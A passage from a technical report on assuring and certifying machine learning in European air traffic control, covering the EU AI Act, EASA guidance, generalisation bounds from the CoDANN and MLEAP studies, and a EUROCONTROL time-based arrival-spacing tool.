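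If the monitor is too sensitive, controllers will see so many of these warnings that they stop paying attention to them. If it is not sensitive enough, they will wrongly assume that the situation is safe when no warning appears. The objectives do not specify the right sensitivity, which depends on the tool and the traffic.

### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI across all sectors and sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport as high-risk where their failure could endanger people's lives.

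The Act applies to ATM mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation safety regulation so that the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) when it adopts detailed ATM rules about AI systems that are safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section. The words "take into account" allow the Commission to adapt the requirements to aviation, so a supplier will have to read the final aviation rules as well as the Act.

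Three of the articles directly concern controllers. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

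EASA's guidance is more demanding than the Act on generalisation. LM-04 calls for a bound on how far performance might fall on new data, whereas a supplier could declare an accuracy figure under Article 15 without one. On oversight, the Act is more specific than might be expected of a general law, because it names over-reliance as something the design must help people avoid. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller), EASA's representative in Southeast Asia links parts of the agency's ethics assessment to Article 14 and to the articles on risk management, data and transparency.

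The dates for the Act's high-risk requirements have moved. They were originally 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a package of simplified AI rules in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). For ATM suppliers, EASA's timetable probably matters more than either pair of dates, because Article 108 takes effect through aviation rules and EASA has not yet published the proposal that would connect its AI specifications to those rules.

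### The missing standard

EASA's objectives set out what a supplier has to show. EASA is relying partly on a joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for methods of showing it. A committee from EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE is preparing the standard. Publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to a June 2026 workshop presentation by ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

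In its 2021 statement of concerns, the committee concluded that traditional methods of development assurance were not sufficient by themselves. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of test coverage. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, so that they can find untested code. In a neural network, every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

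A joint standard could also bring EASA's and the FAA's approaches closer together. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA writes general guidance first, while the FAA learns from individual projects. Both agencies want to use industry standards, so a supplier might eventually be able to prepare much of its evidence once for both.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, compared EASA's guidance with the way European research programmes develop ATM tools. They found no standard method for introducing the certification objectives step by step as a design matures. Developers may work on data quality and explainability first and discover only near the end, when changing the design is expensive, that they cannot show robustness or safe degradation. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues propose assessing the objectives repeatedly from the early stages, together with human factors and legal liability.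 However, their own assessment methods do not cover learning assurance, for which they refer designers to other work.

### Whether people stay in charge

EASA calls this approach human-centric but acknowledges that a human "in the loop" is not enough. Its Level 2 rules show why. The controller must be able to override the software at any time, but has to notice a mistake first. Controllers try to look at each aircraft at least once a minute. If a Level 2 program sends an aircraft to the wrong level just after the controller has looked at it, most of a minute may pass before the next look. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close by up to 15 nautical miles. The override is of little use during that minute unless the program draws attention to what it has done. EASA expects Level 2A systems to give users feedback on the actions they carry out, and how prominent this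 feedback is may matter more for safety than the ability to override.

Controllers also need the skill to take over, and skill fades without practice. Waller's slides list the risk of de-skilling among the subjects of EASA's ethics assessment. Training can reduce this risk only if controllers regularly handle real or simulated traffic without the tool, which takes some of them away from their normal work. Zurich's controllers had no regular practice in fallback mode.

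The organisations that represent controllers have an interest in these questions, including IFATCA, an international federation of professional associations, and, in Europe, the union groupings ETF and ATCEUC. EASA normally publishes the comments on a proposal together with its replies. Those replies were still pending in September 2026, so its record of the consultation did not yet show what any of these bodies had asked for. Their views would be especially useful on the second proposal, which is due to deal with ATM duties and controller licensing. EASA was also preparing a public survey for 2026 on whether people accept AI that makes decisions and whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment (money.ro, *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, 2026).

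Manufacturers' engineers object mainly to the amount and kind of evidence required, whereas controllers' main concern is whether they can realistically do what that evidence assumes. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's position as technologically neutral but "pragmatically conservative", and they would like the European and American approaches to converge or at least coexist. They still consider operational explanations for users especially critical at Levels 1 and 2, where people supervise the system or take the decisions.

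The human-centric label is hardest to justify at Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, one of the two forms of oversight that the draft Issue 03 describes for this level is remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. That person depends on the system to detect when intervention is needed, and then has to understand the traffic within seconds of being called. Zurich's night shift had a similar weakness, because the controller on duty had to realise in time that he needed help before he could call a colleague who was resting in a lounge.

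In delegated oversight, a separate automatic system replaces the human monitor. This could be safer than a tired person at a quiet screen, provided the overseer, unlike NATS's backup in 2023, does not share the weaknesses of the system it monitors. The post presents both forms of oversight as ways to satisfy Article 14, but that article requires oversight by natural persons. An automatic overseer can help them, but someone must still be able to understand the system and stop it. EASA has so far left the matter open, asking other authorities who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

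## Estimating performance on unseen traffic: the CoDANN and MLEAP studies

EASA wants suppliers to state how much worse a trained model might perform in service than in development, but suppliers still need a way to calculate this. EASA has looked for one in two research efforts. Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) consisted of two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding, according to EASA. In its 2024 guidance, EASA planned to use MLEAP's results to specify the methods it expects suppliers to use.

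The first CoDANN project, from July 2019 to March 2020, examined a camera system that guides aircraft to a runway. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined one that spots other aircraft. Both systems work on board aircraft, but in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) consider most of their conclusions valid for machine learning in general.

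### The W-shaped process

The first CoDANN project produced the W-shaped development process that EASA now uses for learning assurance. For a climb model inside a conflict tool, it would run as follows:

1. Requirements: engineers work out what the tool needs from the model, for example a predicted climb rate within 300 feet a minute of the true one for 99 departures in 100.
2. Data management: they collect past departures, correct or remove faulty records and divide the rest into separate sets.
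3. Learning process management: they choose the candidate types of model, the measure of error, and the software and computers for training.
4. Model training: they train candidates, compare them and select one.
5. Learning process verification: they measure the selected model's error on data it has never met and study its failures, which feed into the safety assessment.
6. Model implementation: they convert the model to run on the control centre's computers, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits.
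7. Inference model verification: they check the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy, because the error measured in step 5 belongs to the original version.
8. Independent data and learning verification: they confirm that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. Requirements verification: they test the conflict tool as a whole.

Conventional system development already includes the first and last steps.

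### Training, validation and test data

In step 2, the engineers divide the departures into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose between candidates, such as a small network and a large one. They keep the test set for step 5, when they use it to estimate performance on new traffic.

The validation set cannot provide that estimate because the engineers have already used it to choose a model. If they compare a thousand candidates, a few will score well partly by luck, and the winner is probably one of them. Cima and colleagues correct the first CoDANN report, whose wording could suggest that the test set was also used in selecting the model. Durand and colleagues call the test set a "certification set" and propose that a separate quality team keep it hidden from the developers.

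How the engineers divide the data also affects the result. Departures on the same afternoon share the same wind and temperature. If the engineers assign flights to the training and test sets at random, the model will train on some of that afternoon's flights and be tested on the rest, which is easier than predicting a new day. Testing on whole days kept out of training gives a more realistic estimate.

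### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a climb prediction counts as an error if it misses by more than 300 feet a minute. Let R be the model's error rate over all future departures and R̂ its error rate on a sample. The generalisation gap is R − R̂. Nobody can compute R, because that would require data on every possible departure. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that engineers can only bound the gap, by showing that it is smaller than some margin ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

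The simplest bound applies to a model that engineers have finished training before they look at the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, covers the average of N independent cases that each score between 0 and 1:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a margin of 0.01 at 99.9% confidence, N = ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 38,000 departures. An airport with 400 departures a day reaches that number in about 95 days. But flights that share the same weather are not fully independent, so a careful tester would collect more.

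Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes only 30% more departures, but halving the margin takes four times as many. If the engineers try 1,000 finished models on the same test set and keep the best, they need about 73,000 departures for the same guarantee. This formula no longer applies if they adjust each model after seeing the previous score.

A margin of one percentage point is far too wide for rare failures. If the measured error rate is 1%, the true rate could be as high as 2%. For rare failures, testers can use the rule of three, which also applied to NATS's flight-plan software: after N cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 million at that confidence takes about 300 million cases without a failure. NATS's program handled roughly 3 million flight plans a year, so this would take a century. A single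 failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million cases.

Durand and colleagues give illustrative limits for an automated landing system, to which the rule of three adds the last column here.

| Failure | Severity | Permitted rate per approach | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway not detected | Major | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
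| Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A company could plausibly collect 30,000 approaches but not 3 billion, so test data alone cannot support the strictest requirements, however well the model performs.

### Bounds from the training data

Using the training data to bound the gap would avoid the expense of test cases, but Hoeffding's inequality does not allow this because training has selected the model for its low error on those data. A valid bound based on the training data has to cover every model that training might have selected.

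The classic way to do this uses the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that models of that type can sort into two groups in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √[(d(ln(2N/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / N]

where R̂ is now the error on N training examples. A neural network with a million parameters typically has a VC dimension of at least a million. If it also has a million training examples, the square root comes to about 1.3. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no information, and mathematicians call it vacuous. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 135 billion training examples, against 38,000 test cases with Hoeffding's inequality.

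Large networks often perform well on new data even when their generalisation bounds are vacuous, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a model generalises badly.

### When future traffic differs from the sample

All three estimates assume that future cases come from the same mix as the sample. Suppose a climb model mispredicts 1% of ordinary departures and 20% of heavy long-haul ones. If heavy long-haul flights made up 2% of last year's traffic, the model's overall error rate was 1.4%. If their share grows to 30%, the error rate rises to 6.7%. More test cases from last year would only make the 1.4% estimate more precise.

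Changes in routes and procedures can have the same effect. If an airport stops holding departures at 6,000 feet and lets them climb continuously, a model may keep predicting the old level segment. A collapse in traffic can be harder to recognise as a problem because it seems to make everything easier. When the pandemic removed most European flights in spring 2020, many of the remaining aircraft were nearly empty, and lighter aircraft climb faster. Controllers with little other traffic could also give more shortcuts and uninterrupted climbs. The aircraft types and airports would have been familiar to a model trained on 2019 data, but its climb predictions would probably have been too low.

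MLEAP measured a different kind of shift, between airports. Its consortium was Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells software for checking neural networks. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three applications: transcribing air traffic radio, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The report presents the consortium's findings, which do not bind EASA.

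### Speech recognition away from home

The speech recogniser was meant to help pilots by transcribing controllers' instructions, whatever the speaker's accent. The consortium measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The target was 10% or less.

Airbus's model combined a neural network with older statistical methods to keep up with live speech. The consortium compared it with two open-source transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, each with more than 300 million parameters. One had been trained on real Czech air traffic recordings and the other on the same recordings plus simulated exchanges. The consortium then fine-tuned both by continuing their training on Airbus's recordings from French airports. It tested every version on French recordings held back from training and on ATCO2,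 a public collection of 560 transmissions by Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian speakers.

| Model | Word error rate, French airports | Word error rate, ATCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus's model | 11.4% | 91.1% |
| Transformer trained on Czech and simulated recordings | 43.7% | 45.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 15.1% | 28.8% |
| Transformer trained on Czech recordings only | 34.6% | 36.3% |
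| The same, after fine-tuning | 14.8% | 29.9% |

Airbus's model was the best of the five on French recordings and came close to the target, but its transcripts of ATCO2 recordings were almost useless. The consortium's explanations include unfamiliar accents, different recording equipment, and names of airports, waypoints and airlines that were absent from the model's training data, but it did not test these separately. Accent is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ATCO2 includes French speakers.

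Sampling error cannot explain the difference. The French test set was a tenth of 6,826 transmissions, or about 680. If each counts as an independent case with an error rate between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about five percentage points at 95% confidence. Moving to ATCO2 raised the error rate by 80 points. A supplier could therefore have reported the French result with a correct statistical bound and still have misled a buyer in Prague about how the system would perform there.

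Fine-tuning on French recordings also improved the transformers on ATCO2, perhaps because real radio noise is similar everywhere. But they still made almost twice as many errors on ATCO2 as on French recordings, and nobody had checked whether they could run in real time. Adding data did not always help. Before fine-tuning, the transformer also trained on simulated exchanges, which are much cleaner than real radio, did worse than the one trained without them.

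These models are several years old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors on both collections. The consortium took its 10% target from research on what users will accept, not from a safety analysis. If each word had an independent 10% chance of error, a recogniser would make at least one mistake in about 65% of ten-word instructions. Word error rate also counts a harmless mistake in a greeting the same as a potentially dangerous one in a flight level. The consortium considered OpenAI's Whisper too, but found it too slow and cited research showing that it sometimes adds whole phrases that nobody spoke.

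An air traffic control provider should test a tool on local recordings before relying on it. A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 740 transmissions. At the average length of Airbus's recordings, that is little more than half an hour of speech, although it should come from many speakers and days. A test of that size would easily detect a failure like the one on ATCO2, but it would be far too small to show that the recogniser almost never confuses two flight levels.

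### The bounds on real aviation models

The consortium also used four published formulas to calculate generalisation bounds for all three applications. It calculated them before training, with cautious assumptions about the finished model, and again after training, with the model's actual parameters. A bound is useful only if it is well below 1.

| Application | Parameters | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
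|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| Damage detection | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 per network | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

The bounds for speech and images were vacuous, and the consortium estimated that tight ones would require more than a billion training examples. The bounds for ACAS Xu were much better because its networks are small and have a lot of data. It uses 45 networks to compress a table of 600 million entries, so each network has about 1,000 examples per parameter.

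ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case, because the table already contains the answers the networks have to reproduce. Even there, a tight bound did not guarantee correct commands. The networks estimate a cost for each possible manoeuvre, and the system chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest cost. When two costs differ by only 1%, a very small error can reverse the choice.

Suppliers can tighten a bound by making the model smaller, but this lowers performance somewhat. In a trial with pictures of clothing, the consortium reduced a network to about 425,000 parameters. One bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, and accuracy on the test pictures fell from 91% to 89%. A supplier who reduced a model only to improve the figure in the safety file might give controllers a slightly worse tool.

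### Checking the data and the model's robustness

All these estimates depend on representative data, but MLEAP found no direct way to measure representativeness. The *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) lists more than fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of a data set. None of the tools MLEAP tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation. The tools gave some useful information about tables and images but none about speech. Part of the difficulty is inherent, because judging whether a sample represents future traffic requires knowing what that traffic will be like.

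Representative data can also contain too few rare cases for a model to learn from. If heavy long-haul flights are 2% of departures, engineers may want to add more of them to the training set. The clothing trial suggests that adding too many could increase errors. The consortium added slightly rotated and shifted copies of the pictures to 60,000 originals. Errors on the test set fell until there were about 40,000 copies, then rose as the training set came to resemble the test set less.

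Durand and colleagues would include extra rare cases in a test set and weight each by how often it occurs in operation, so that the extra cases don't distort the overall result. The climb model's testers could measure the 20% error rate precisely on a large sample of heavy flights, then give it a weight of 2% in the overall error rate. Reporting the error rates for heavy flights and other flights separately would be even better, because a provider could then recalculate the overall rate when its traffic changes.

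MLEAP's robustness tests used the damage detector and some examples from outside aviation. Blurring or brightening the photographs sharply reduced the detector's performance at most of the strengths tested. The consortium also tried formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every possible change to an input within set limits. Using Numalis's tool, it examined 48 photographs and showed that the detector kept its detections as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than one step. For larger changes, the tool's approximations were too coarse to prove anything. The proof covered wrong detections as well as correct ones, so it did not show that the detections were right.

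The consortium also tested the stability of training by removing a single example from the training set of a heartbeat classifier and retraining it. Accuracy on the training data changed by about 1%, but accuracy on the test data rose or fell by around 10%. Some of this variation may come from the randomness of training itself. Whatever the cause, a supplier who retrains a model on almost the same data needs to test it again, because the old version's results are weak evidence about the new one.

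### Whether bounds can support certification

The argument for bounds is that safety engineers already combine the failure rates of a system's parts to estimate how often the whole will fail, and they could include an upper limit on a model's error rate in that calculation. Cima and colleagues take this approach, provided that a monitor checks whether inputs still match the mix that the developers identified. Future Transport News' *Explainable AI* (2022) introduces a video that makes a similar case. Its makers doubt that explainability can bring neural networks within the DO-178C software standard and would instead demonstrate generalisation and measure "domain gaps", the differences between training and real conditions.

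MLEAP's results are the main evidence against relying on bounds, but they apply only to bounds that depend on a model's size. Hoeffding's inequality has no term for the number of parameters, so 38,000 independent test cases give the same margin for a speech recogniser with 310 million parameters as for a network with 13,000. A supplier can therefore meet a moderate requirement with a large, carefully managed test set. It remains difficult to show that failures are extremely rare, or that the bound still applies after the traffic has changed.

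Conformal prediction, which MLEAP looked at briefly, gives a range for each prediction, whereas bounds describe only an average. For the climb model, engineers could set aside 999 departures, rank the model's errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th. If that error is 400 feet a minute, a range extending 400 feet a minute either side of each new prediction will include the true climb rate at least 99% of the time. But the 99% is again an average over all flights, so the range could be right for nearly every short-haul departure and wrong for many heavy ones. The 99% figure also stops being valid when the mix of flights changes.

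Some researchers, including Vidot and colleagues, hope to get tighter bounds from PAC-Bayesian theory, which allows some of the models that training could produce to be more likely than others. Engineers first assign probabilities P to the possible models, and training changes these to Q. The bound then depends on how far Q is from P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a large network can have a small bound if training changed it only a little. Three of MLEAP's four formulas were of this kind. After training, the best of them still gave a bound of 90 for speech recognition, so for models of that size the approach is still a research topic and not yet a method suppliers can use.

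Formal verification avoids the statistical assumptions because a proof covers every input in a region, however rare. But according to Durand and colleagues, the available tools are slow and work only with small, simple networks. These tools may suit a compact climb model with a few physical quantities as inputs. For instance, an engineer could try to prove that a heavier take-off weight never increases the predicted climb rate, all else being equal. An equivalent rule for speech is hard to write because no single sound sample has a meaning by itself.

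Durand and colleagues prefer a statistical verifier that uses a simulator to search for failures. It concentrates on conditions where failures seem likely, then corrects for how often those conditions occur. This requires far fewer cases than random sampling, but the result depends partly on the simulator, which has to reproduce whatever makes the real model fail. For example, a simulator with only French waypoint names would not have revealed the problem on ATCO2.

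Restricting the ODD is the most practical way to handle known differences between sites. Airbus's model could have an ODD of French airports, where its 11% error rate applies, and each new airport would need its own data and tests. The same approach would suit an arrival-spacing tool. However, providers would lose much of the benefit of buying a tool that others have already tested. Restriction would also not have helped a climb model in 2020 unless its ODD included take-off weight.

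The remaining option is to protect the system from the model's mistakes. In one design for ACAS Xu, engineers identify in advance the situations where the networks disagree with the original table, and the controller software switches to the table there. Similarly, Durand and colleagues can accept one missed runway in 10,000 because conventional software limits and checks what their detector does.

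Adding a monitor to a model does not by itself reduce the number of real cases needed for testing. If the model fails once in 10,000 cases and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, a dangerous output gets through once in 10 million cases. By the rule of three, testing that combined rate directly takes about 30 million cases, while testing the model's own rate takes only 30,000. But confirming the monitor's rate takes about 3,000 model failures, all of them caught, and the model produces that many only in about 30 million cases. Engineers can create artificial failures instead, but then they have to show that these resemble the real ones.

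## A machine-learned spacing tool for final approach

In arrival spacing, engineers can measure a model's error on a large sample of real landings and add a safety margin to match. In 2022, De Petris and colleagues, from EUROCONTROL and two companies, published a framework for doing this. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* describes their most developed example in more detail.

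### Why the distance depends on speed

Every aircraft leaves a wake of rotating air, which can roll a smaller aircraft behind it. On final approach, the straight stretch before the runway, the follower flies almost the same path as the leader, so the controller has to keep it far enough back for the wake to weaken or drift away. The gap must also meet the radar separation minimum, usually 2.5 or 3 nautical miles on final approach, and give the leader time to leave the runway.

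Wake rules traditionally set the distance between aircraft. SESAR JU's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED Final Version for V3* (2022), an operating concept from the European partnership for ATM research, includes a scheme with six aircraft categories, under which an Airbus A320 stays 4 miles behind a Boeing 777 and a light aircraft stays 8 miles behind an Airbus A380.

A wake decays over time, and how long an aircraft takes to fly a given distance depends on its ground speed. Four miles take 103 seconds at 140 knots and 96 seconds at 150, so a follower that flies 10 knots faster than expected reaches the wake seven seconds sooner. A headwind slows aircraft over the ground, which lengthens the time between them. Llobet Lopez (2021), in *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation*, gives 122 seconds for 5 miles in a low headwind and 141 in a strong one. If every pair were 5 miles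 apart, the strong wind would reduce landings from about 29 an hour to 25.

Time-based separation keeps the time constant and changes the distance. In the strong headwind, 122 seconds correspond to about 4.3 miles. Controllers cannot work this out for each pair of aircraft while they direct traffic, so a tool calculates the distance and marks it on their screens. To do so, the tool has to predict the follower's speed over the miles ahead.

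### From a prediction to a buffer

EUROCONTROL trains the models separately for each airport on recorded radar tracks, flight details and weather. The inputs include aircraft type, airline and wind. Engineers use past traffic and local expertise to set an operational design domain (ODD) for each kind of data, and discard records outside it.

One model predicts the follower's time to fly to the runway. It consists of several small models, each for a different distance from the runway. Each is an ElasticNet, which multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which reduces many of the unhelpful weights to zero. Engineers can read these weights, unlike the parameters of a neural network. The tool then finds the distance at which the predicted time equals the required time.

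The prediction describes average behaviour, so many followers will fly faster than it predicts. If the tool expects 140 knots and the follower flies 150, it needs 4.3 miles instead of 4 to stay 103 seconds behind. A separate buffer model predicts how much distance to add. Engineers train it on recorded landings by calculating the time gap each follower would have had at the predicted distance and how much that differs from the required gap. The model uses gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

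The buffer model estimates a quantile of these differences instead of their average. If the provider accepts an error rate of 2%, the buffer should be large enough in 98% of cases. Training usually penalises a shortfall 49 times as heavily as an equal excess (0.98 against 0.02). The buffer is then larger for flights whose speeds are harder to predict.

If f(x) is the predicted distance for a flight with inputs x, b(x) the buffer and y the distance it turns out to need, the requirement is

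P(f(x) + b(x) < y) ≤ α

where α is the accepted error rate. De Petris and colleagues want this rate to be about the same for all kinds of flight, so that good results for common aircraft cannot hide bad ones for rare aircraft. The provider chooses α with the regulator's agreement, for example from how often aircraft are too close today. An error rate of 2% would be alarming if each error meant an accident, but here it means only that the follower is closer than the target. Controllers also usually leave some extra room.

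For time-based separation, EASA's example has three targets instead of one. They come from the time gaps that the ordinary distance rules produce in low wind. Suppose half of those gaps are shorter than 122 seconds, 10% are shorter than 117 and 1% are shorter than 112. In any other wind, the tool must choose a distance that leaves no more than 50%, 10% and 1% of flights below those times. The aim is to be at least as safe as before. However, the targets limit how often gaps fall below these times, not how far below they fall, so a flight in the shortest 1% could have a gap of 111 seconds or 95.

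### Limits from outside the model

The tool does not show the controller the model's distance directly. It calculates a buffered distance for each of the three wake targets (D₅₀, D₁₀ and D₁) and another for the time the leader needs to clear the runway. It then combines them with the ordinary wake table and the radar minimum:

D_wake = min(D_table, max(D₅₀, D₁₀, D₁))

D = max(D_radar, D_wake, D_runway)

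Suppose the wake table gives 5 miles, the three buffered distances are 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4, the radar minimum is 3 and the runway needs 3.6. The controller sees 4.4 miles. If a fault raised the wake prediction to 6 miles, the tool would show 5, and if a fault lowered it to 2, the tool would show 3.6.

If the model made a smaller mistake, such as giving 3.8 miles when the follower needed 4.4, none of these limits would correct it, and at 128 knots the gap would be 17 seconds too short. The runway distance depends on the same speed prediction, so the radar minimum is the only lower limit that is independent of the model. It protects against collision but is often too short to protect against wake, so wake protection depends on the buffers and on knowing when not to use them.

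### Rare aircraft and unusual winds

Before the tool enters service, engineers check where the models are reliable enough to use. They sort landings not used in training by wind, runway, aircraft type, airline and certain combinations of these. A group counts as covered if neither its error rate nor a statistical upper bound on that rate exceeds the target by more than a small tolerance. With a 1% target and no tolerance, an aircraft type would need about 300 landings with no errors to pass at 95% confidence.

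The tool uses the machine-learned models only if the training data covers the flight and its leader in every respect. Otherwise it uses simpler, more cautious calculations based on the average airspeed for that aircraft type in similar wind and a large buffer derived from the training data. If the type is too rare for an average, the tool assumes the worst case in its wake category. These flights may get more room than they need, but De Petris and colleagues expect little loss of capacity because such pairs are rare by definition.

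For unusual flights, such as the heavy long-haul departures in the climb example, the tool shows a larger distance, which is more useful than a low-confidence warning. It still needs an input that distinguishes them from other flights.

Checking airline and aircraft type separately can also mislead. De Petris and colleagues point out that one badly predicted aircraft type could make a whole airline uncovered, including its well-predicted flights. This wastes capacity, but it is more dangerous to miss a badly predicted combination of airline and type. Suppose the models fail on 10 of an airline's 50 landings with a certain type. If the airline has 5,000 landings in total and the type has 10,000 across all airlines, those failures add only 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points to the two error rates. The airline and the type could both pass even though one in five flights of that combination was too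 close. Checking each combination would reveal this, but many would have too few landings to judge.

### How engineers test the whole tool

The framework calls for four separate datasets: one to train the speed predictions, one to train the buffers, one to define coverage and the fallback, and one for the final test. The arrival tool uses only three, with the speed and buffer models sharing a dataset. If the speed model fits that dataset too closely, its errors there will be smaller than on new data, and the buffers will be too small. The coverage check should detect this and send more flights to the fallback, so the main drawback should be lost capacity.

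The final test uses the distances the controller would see, because errors in the separate models may cancel out or add up. Engineers check the error rates overall and then by type of aircraft pair and wind. They also run artificial cases, including very rare ones, and compare the results with those of a simple physical model that uses only aircraft type and wind. The machine-learned distances should be smaller than the physical model's for common flights and larger for rare ones, and engineers must investigate the biggest differences. In its example, EASA sets a general requirement that the two sets of results be "in line" statistically and notes that the real criteria still need to be defined. Engineers also alter the training data slightly to check that the distances stay nearly the same.

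This comparison provides development explainability, as does keeping the average prediction separate from the buffer. If a distance looks odd, an engineer can see whether the tool predicted an unusual speed or the prediction was uncertain.

De Petris and colleagues tested their framework on three tools, each with data from a different major European airport. They do not report how many landings they used, the error rates they measured or the share of flights that needed the fallback. The only performance figure they give is a gain in runway capacity of up to 5% at peak hours in low wind, and more in stronger wind. At 36 landings an hour, 5% is almost two extra landings an hour. The gain is for the whole tool, so it does not show how much machine learning adds. The paper is therefore good evidence for the method, but only weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

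Arrival spacing is much easier to assure than most uses of machine learning in ATM. The task is narrow because aircraft follow one another along a straight path, and radar shows the actual flying time within minutes of each prediction. A runway with 36 landings an hour for 15 hours a day produces almost 200,000 examples a year. When a prediction is uncertain, leaving a larger gap is a safe alternative. A tool that proposes turns has none of these advantages to the same degree, because recordings do not show what would have happened if the controller had chosen another turn, and a larger turn may create a new conflict. Even for arrivals, the test assumes the follower would have flown at the same speed with a different gap, although controllers sometimes adjust speeds to correct the gap.

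The framework's other two tools are less mature, and the 2022 paper reports only local tests for them. One counts down to when a controller can safely clear the next departure for take-off. The other uses laser measurements of earlier wakes to predict how quickly a wake will drift away or decay, and reduces the separation accordingly. It allows no reduction if the wind is unlike its training data.

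### What the controller sees

The tool marks two positions behind each leading aircraft with chevrons. In EUROCONTROL's demonstration, the red one shows the minimum distance that must remain when the leader reaches the runway. The black one is further back, because the gap usually shrinks as the leader slows to land. In one of Llobet Lopez's examples, an Airbus A340 has slowed to 135 knots while the A319 behind it is still flying at 160, so the gap shrinks by about 0.4 miles a minute.

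EASA classes the red chevron as Level 1A because it replaces a table that controllers already used. The black chevron is Level 1B because controllers never had this figure before and are not trained to work it out. They may put an aircraft ahead of the black chevron as long as they keep the distance marked by the red one. In its example, EASA envisages software assurance level 3, the strictest level its ceiling allows, but the provider and its authority have to confirm this.

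According to EASA, the controller keeps full authority, but because controllers cannot check a wake distance, in practice this mostly means they are free to leave more room. It is more realistic to hold them responsible for the facts they give the tool. SESAR JU's operating concept makes approach controllers responsible for the landing order, aircraft types, intended landing speeds and runways that the tool uses. Cappellazzo, in *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*, gives 4 miles for an A320 behind an Airbus A350 but only 2.5 behind a Boeing 767, so listing the wrong aircraft as the leader could remove more than a third of the gap. The tool has alerts for aircraft that are out of order, flying at an unexpected speed or catching up with the one ahead.

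### When the wind data or the tool fail

The tool needs a forecast of the wind along the approach 7 to 10 minutes ahead, because it calculates the distance while the follower still has 15 to 25 miles to fly. Some airports may have only the latest measurement. SESAR JU asks them to use several years of records to study how much the wind can change in 10 minutes, and then decide whether they need an extra buffer or a wind limit. If the strong headwind in the earlier example faded after the tool had set 4.3 miles, the follower would be about 105 seconds behind instead of 122.

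The tool also has a distance-based mode, which takes the wake minimum directly from the table and is the obvious fallback if the wind data disappear. EASA's example does not specify what triggers the change, but one of its safety criteria is that choosing or changing modes must not make wake separation less safe. Llobet Lopez adds that users should always know which mode is active and learn promptly of any change. Knowing the mode was not enough at Zurich in 2002, so the display or the training also has to make clear what each mode changes.

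If the chevrons disappear altogether, controllers return to the airport's standard separation. SESAR JU's *PJ.02-W2-14.3 SPR-INTEROP/OSED Part I*, which concerns approaches at two different angles, requires them to have the separation tables available. This is particularly important where the tool uses a separate distance for each pair of aircraft types. The European version covers 103 types, giving more than 10,000 combinations, too many to memorise.

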